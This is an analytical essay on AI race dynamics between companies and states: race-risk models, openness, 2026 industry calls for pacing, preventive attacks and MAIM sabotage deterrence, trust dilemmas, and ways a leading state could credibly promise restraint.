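When skill is public, going from five very hostile teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%, which is an argument for concentration. Halving the hostility among the five teams instead cuts it to 45%, nearly as much, and leaves power less concentrated. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

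Having more teams can lower the risk. If skill matters greatly (µ = 4), hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than to beat one.

Knowing a competitor's skill can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The effect reverses when hostility and skill differences are both small. With e = 0.2 and µ = 0.5, two teams that each know only their own skill run a 72% risk of disaster, and making skill public cuts it to 35%. Publishing the scores of internal models, as Kokotajlo proposes, would therefore be safer among competitors who could live with each other's success.

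The model leaves out customers who refuse an unsafe product and regulators who forbid one. It also leaves out disasters that the losing teams might cause later, which are part of the argument from numbers. It is useful for identifying which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Openness and the leader's room to pause

When skill levels are public, the leader trades its lead for safety. If hostility is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the other teams cut the lead in half, the risk rises to 70%.

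Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives openness as one reason such a gap might close. He uses the word mainly to mean publishing source code, methods and scientific ideas as soon as possible. Developers with the same methods would differ mostly in their data and computing power, so more of them would be close to the frontier.

He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to let someone else go first. Among many close competitors, at least one would probably be willing to go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

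Bostrom favours some forms of openness, such as sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a developer's plans and goals. He also accepts that publishing research makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. If methods are public, success depends more on computing power, which governments can control more easily than ideas.

This argument counts more against publishing research than against broad access. A company can sell answers to a billion customers without telling anyone how it trained the model. Competitors can train their own models on those answers, a method called distillation, so selling access also helps them, but they still need months to catch up. A company that publishes its weights and methods loses much more of the lead time it might need for safety.

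The main objection, which Hadshar and Davidson raise, is that companies also compete on safety. In a small example from September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same within hours. But a company gives up far less by inviting evaluators than by waiting six months. Competition is more likely to produce visible safety measures that require little sacrifice than a long delay that lets a competitor overtake.

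### The calls for pacing in 2026

People inside the companies have described the pressure. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a way to let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, according to Quartz (2026).

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for setting a common pace. Some of the signatories help set the current pace, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

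In statements quoted in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing AI development, but neither promised to slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing pacing arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

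Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026).

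Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, describes his plan:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuous access to check its safety practices, models and training.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate with each other.
3. Countries coordinate worldwide, possibly with a speed limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, the only one that a company can take alone.

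The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) lists several reasons why the companies hesitated to agree to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. They also feared that such an agreement might break competition law and that Chinese developers would overtake them. The legal problem is the easiest to solve, because a government could permit the agreement or order a slowdown. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

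These statements are good evidence that the people in charge feel pressure to keep going. They are also convenient for those people, since an executive who promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a leading company can stop some of its work on its own for up to two weeks, which is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

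### When a rival state might attack

A long lead gives a careful company time to pause, but a long lead between states can be dangerous because the state that is behind may fear that it will soon be unable to defend itself.

Suppose that a government thinks a leading state has a probability q of using AI to gain dominance. Dominance would cost the government L, and an attack on the AI project would cost it C, including the leader's retaliation. If the attack is sure to stop the project, the government expects to gain from a preventive attack when:

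q × L > C

These numbers are only illustrative. If L is 100 and C is 30, the government has a reason to attack once q exceeds 0.3. If the leader guarantees the government access to the same AI, L might fall to 40, because the government would share the economic benefits and could defend itself better. The threshold then rises to 0.75.

| Situation | Loss from dominance (L) | Cost of attacking (C) | The government has a reason to attack if q exceeds |
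|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Guaranteed access | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Promised access, with a 50% chance that the leader keeps its promise | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
| No access, and the attack has only a 50% chance of working | 100 | 30 | 0.60 |
| No access, but sabotage is cheap | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

A promise that the government only half believes raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.43, less than a third of the improvement a guarantee would bring. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper about how the United States could reassure its rivals, describes two good reasons not to believe such a promise.

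Rivals may doubt a leading state's promise for two reasons. The first, called the "power shift problem", is that the leader makes the promise while it still needs other states' cooperation, but would have to keep it after AI had made that cooperation much less important. The second, called the "type shift problem", is that presidents and generals change, and the same person may want different things after gaining enormous power, so even a rival that fully trusts the current president has reason to worry about the future.

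The leader could end access to a hosted service without breaking into anything. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off foreign customers in an evening, including those in friendly countries. A rival's general staff would assume that the same could happen in a crisis, when it most needed the AI.

Access could also change q. A state that uses nearly the best AI in its own research may keep up, which makes dominance less likely. But if the leader withholds the models it uses for its own research, it may continue to pull ahead while using its customers' fees to buy more chips.

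### The trap in a national race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A government that knows this also has a reason to attack a rival's project before it is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons.

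Better security does not solve the problem. If foreign spies can steal the leader's work, rivals keep up and the leader gains little by racing. If spies cannot steal it, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do, in which case it has no reason to race them.
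- It hides the project, which is unlikely to work because the data centres, power supply and staff would be so conspicuous.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

The last possibility shows how hard it is to satisfy companies and states at once, because a lead long enough for a developer to build Bostrom's six-month safety mechanism could also make a rival state believe it was about to lose.

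They recommend that states agree not to build superintelligence. Many people expect such an agreement to fail because each side would gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that a race is so dangerous that a state would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too. They call this a trust dilemma and give an example with the following payoffs to each state:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
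|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/9. Inspectors would not need to be very reliable, because each state would only have to be about 11% sure that the other was holding back.

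This result depends heavily on the payoffs. In the example, a state that holds back while its rival races ends up only slightly worse off than if both had raced. A government that fears conquest might value holding back alone at −20 instead of 0, and would then need to be at least 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. If it thought winning the race was worth 12, racing would be better whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

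Inspectors checking compliance need to see enough to detect cheating, but each side fears that they will also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need the very largest data centres and no civilian business would depend on it yet. They think controls on all AI are unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable.

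Wide commercial access may make inspectors' task harder. When companies run large data centres to serve a billion customers, a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips are answering questions or training the next model. Inspectors would need to check the computations themselves, for instance with the chips that Aarne and Petrie propose.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act without waiting for an agreement. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

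They expect the measures against a project to escalate:

1. Spies find out what the developer is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training, the weights or the chips.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a developer could protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, place data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI inspectors could report whether a project followed the rules while keeping its secrets confidential. These measures should also help states spare data centres that only serve ordinary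 customers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before the danger arrives, based on an estimate of what an unfinished model will be able to do. Developers release better models every few months, and no signal as visible as a missile launch distinguishes an ordinary improvement from a bid for dominance.

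Reducing an attacker's losses from sabotage also has two opposite effects. It discourages a leader from trying to dominate, but it lets a frightened rival act on weaker evidence. In the illustration, cutting those losses from 30 to 10 lowers the threshold for attacking from 0.30 to 0.10. The leader might also attack in return.

Secret sabotage is hard to tell from an accident. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this an advantage, because training runs often go wrong anyway and a victim might not notice. But a government that expects sabotage may also see it where there is none, as many people did during the November outages.

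Experts also disagree about whether such a standoff is needed. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at one extreme of expert opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and a group led by Burdette at the other. They also cite several researchers who doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage. To use such an advantage, the leader would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several difficult technical feats at once. If these sceptics are right, sabotage could start a war over a danger that did not exist.

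Shared access might strengthen the restraint that MAIM is meant to provide. If a rival's banks and hospitals ran on the leader's data centres, the rival would harm itself by attacking them. If this raised C from 30 to 50 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 0.5. If the rival also had guaranteed access, L would be 40 and no value of q would justify an attack. But the leader could threaten to cut off those banks and hospitals.

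### Sharing that the leader cannot take back

Shared access reassures a rival most when the leader cannot revoke it. The chips Aarne and Petrie propose could provide such access without letting the rival extract the model's weights, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

Even with a permanent copy of last year's model, a rival could fear the leader's newest one, so the agreement would have to cover later models too. The leader would need a continuing reason to hand them over.

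*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests such a reason. In the draft paper's mathematical model, two competitors try to reach a major advance in AI, and some discoveries along the way harm both. The leader offers to share some of its discoveries if the follower gives up the most dangerous research.

Paying the follower not to race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid every year, it would stop once the follower could no longer catch up. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Open Global Investment has the same weakness as payments, because it offers rival states dividends rather than knowledge.

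When both the prize for being first and the benefits of smaller advances are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead has nothing to fear from the follower, and a follower that is very close would rather try to win. Nobody has shown whether the present gap of several months between American and Chinese developers is in the right range. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can work even with imperfect monitoring, which matters because neither country is likely to let the other see everything.

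Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a historical example of trading access for restraint, states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power in return. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances also helped keep that number low. Critics suspect that the civilian help sometimes spread weapons skills. That worry is more serious for general AI, since a model that helps design better crops may also help design the next model.

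#### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest argue that if the United States gained a decisive advantage anyway, it would have to convince its rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

Spending money to show good intentions would not help. A government that planned to conquer its rivals would pay even more willingly than a peaceful one, because it would gain more if they did not attack first. A promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If an aggressive government values domination at 100, a penalty of 60 will not stop it. Public embarrassment is probably much too small a penalty, especially if American voters do not mind their government breaking a promise to an enemy.

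One of their more promising ideas is to place many AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The host might also run a shared model on some of the chips, so that the US government could not end the rival's access by ordering an American company to cut it off. However, the United States might capture the chips by force, and losing them might matter little to a country made rich by AI.

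Patell and Guest also propose training American AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over the use of force. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

These proposals look more useful once we account for a rival's uncertainty. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it for conquest. If it gives each a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5%, well below the 30% threshold in the illustration, and a little reassurance may then be enough. If the rival is certain of the first two, the United States would have to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of conquest below 30% by reassurance alone.

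### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Political scientists have debated for decades whether the spread of a dangerous technology can keep the peace. In 1981 Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. In his view, a state can deter an enemy that has more weapons as long as enough of its own would survive an attack to destroy a few cities in return, because no government would accept that loss for a conquest.

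Scott Sagan replied that armed forces, not perfectly rational states, control the weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war, fail to protect their weapons from a first strike, or hide accidents that make them look bad. In his view, more nuclear states meant more organisations that could make a fatal mistake. Waltz and Sagan set out their arguments in their 1995 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

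Waltz's point about survival implies that a nuclear power can tolerate a rival with better AI as long as the rival cannot find its submarines or disable its missiles. Protecting those forces may do more for strategic stability than giving every power an equally good model.

But a model is not a deterrent in itself, because a year-old model may be useless against a newer one, whereas a nuclear weapon from 1981 can still destroy a city. Waltz was also writing about governments, which have territory to lose and cannot easily hide, so his argument does not support publishing weights that a terrorist could use anonymously.

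Sagan's argument applies more fully to AI. For example, OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. With more developers, more organisations could miss warnings, although competitors might notice some mistakes that a sole developer would hide.

The nuclear record on preventive attacks is mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China do, so attacking data centres in either country would be much riskier for the attacker, which is a reason to expect secret sabotage before missiles.

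### Restrictions on foreign access in 2026

The United States and China both considered tighter limits on the exchange of AI in 2026. The Trump administration issued the June order and reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models. China's commerce ministry reportedly discussed export limits with technology companies.

Chinese export limits would be a large change because Chinese developers supply many of the strongest open-weight models. The reports describe only talks, and a rule could take several forms. A ban on publishing weights would affect every foreign user of future models, while a ban on hosted services for certain countries would affect only customers in those countries.

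Each government has security reasons for such limits. A state that has just learned how well a model can attack computer networks will not want to give it to a rival. Export limits can also lengthen a lead, giving careful developers more time. But they make any later promise of shared access harder to believe, because both governments will have shown that they see the best models as national assets.

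If India or France cannot rely on either American or Chinese models, it has a stronger reason to pay for its own. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more developers and more hostility both usually raise the risk. Governments could make other countries less likely to build their own models by restricting only named abilities, such as writing attack programs, and by publishing the rules in advance, but the June order did neither.
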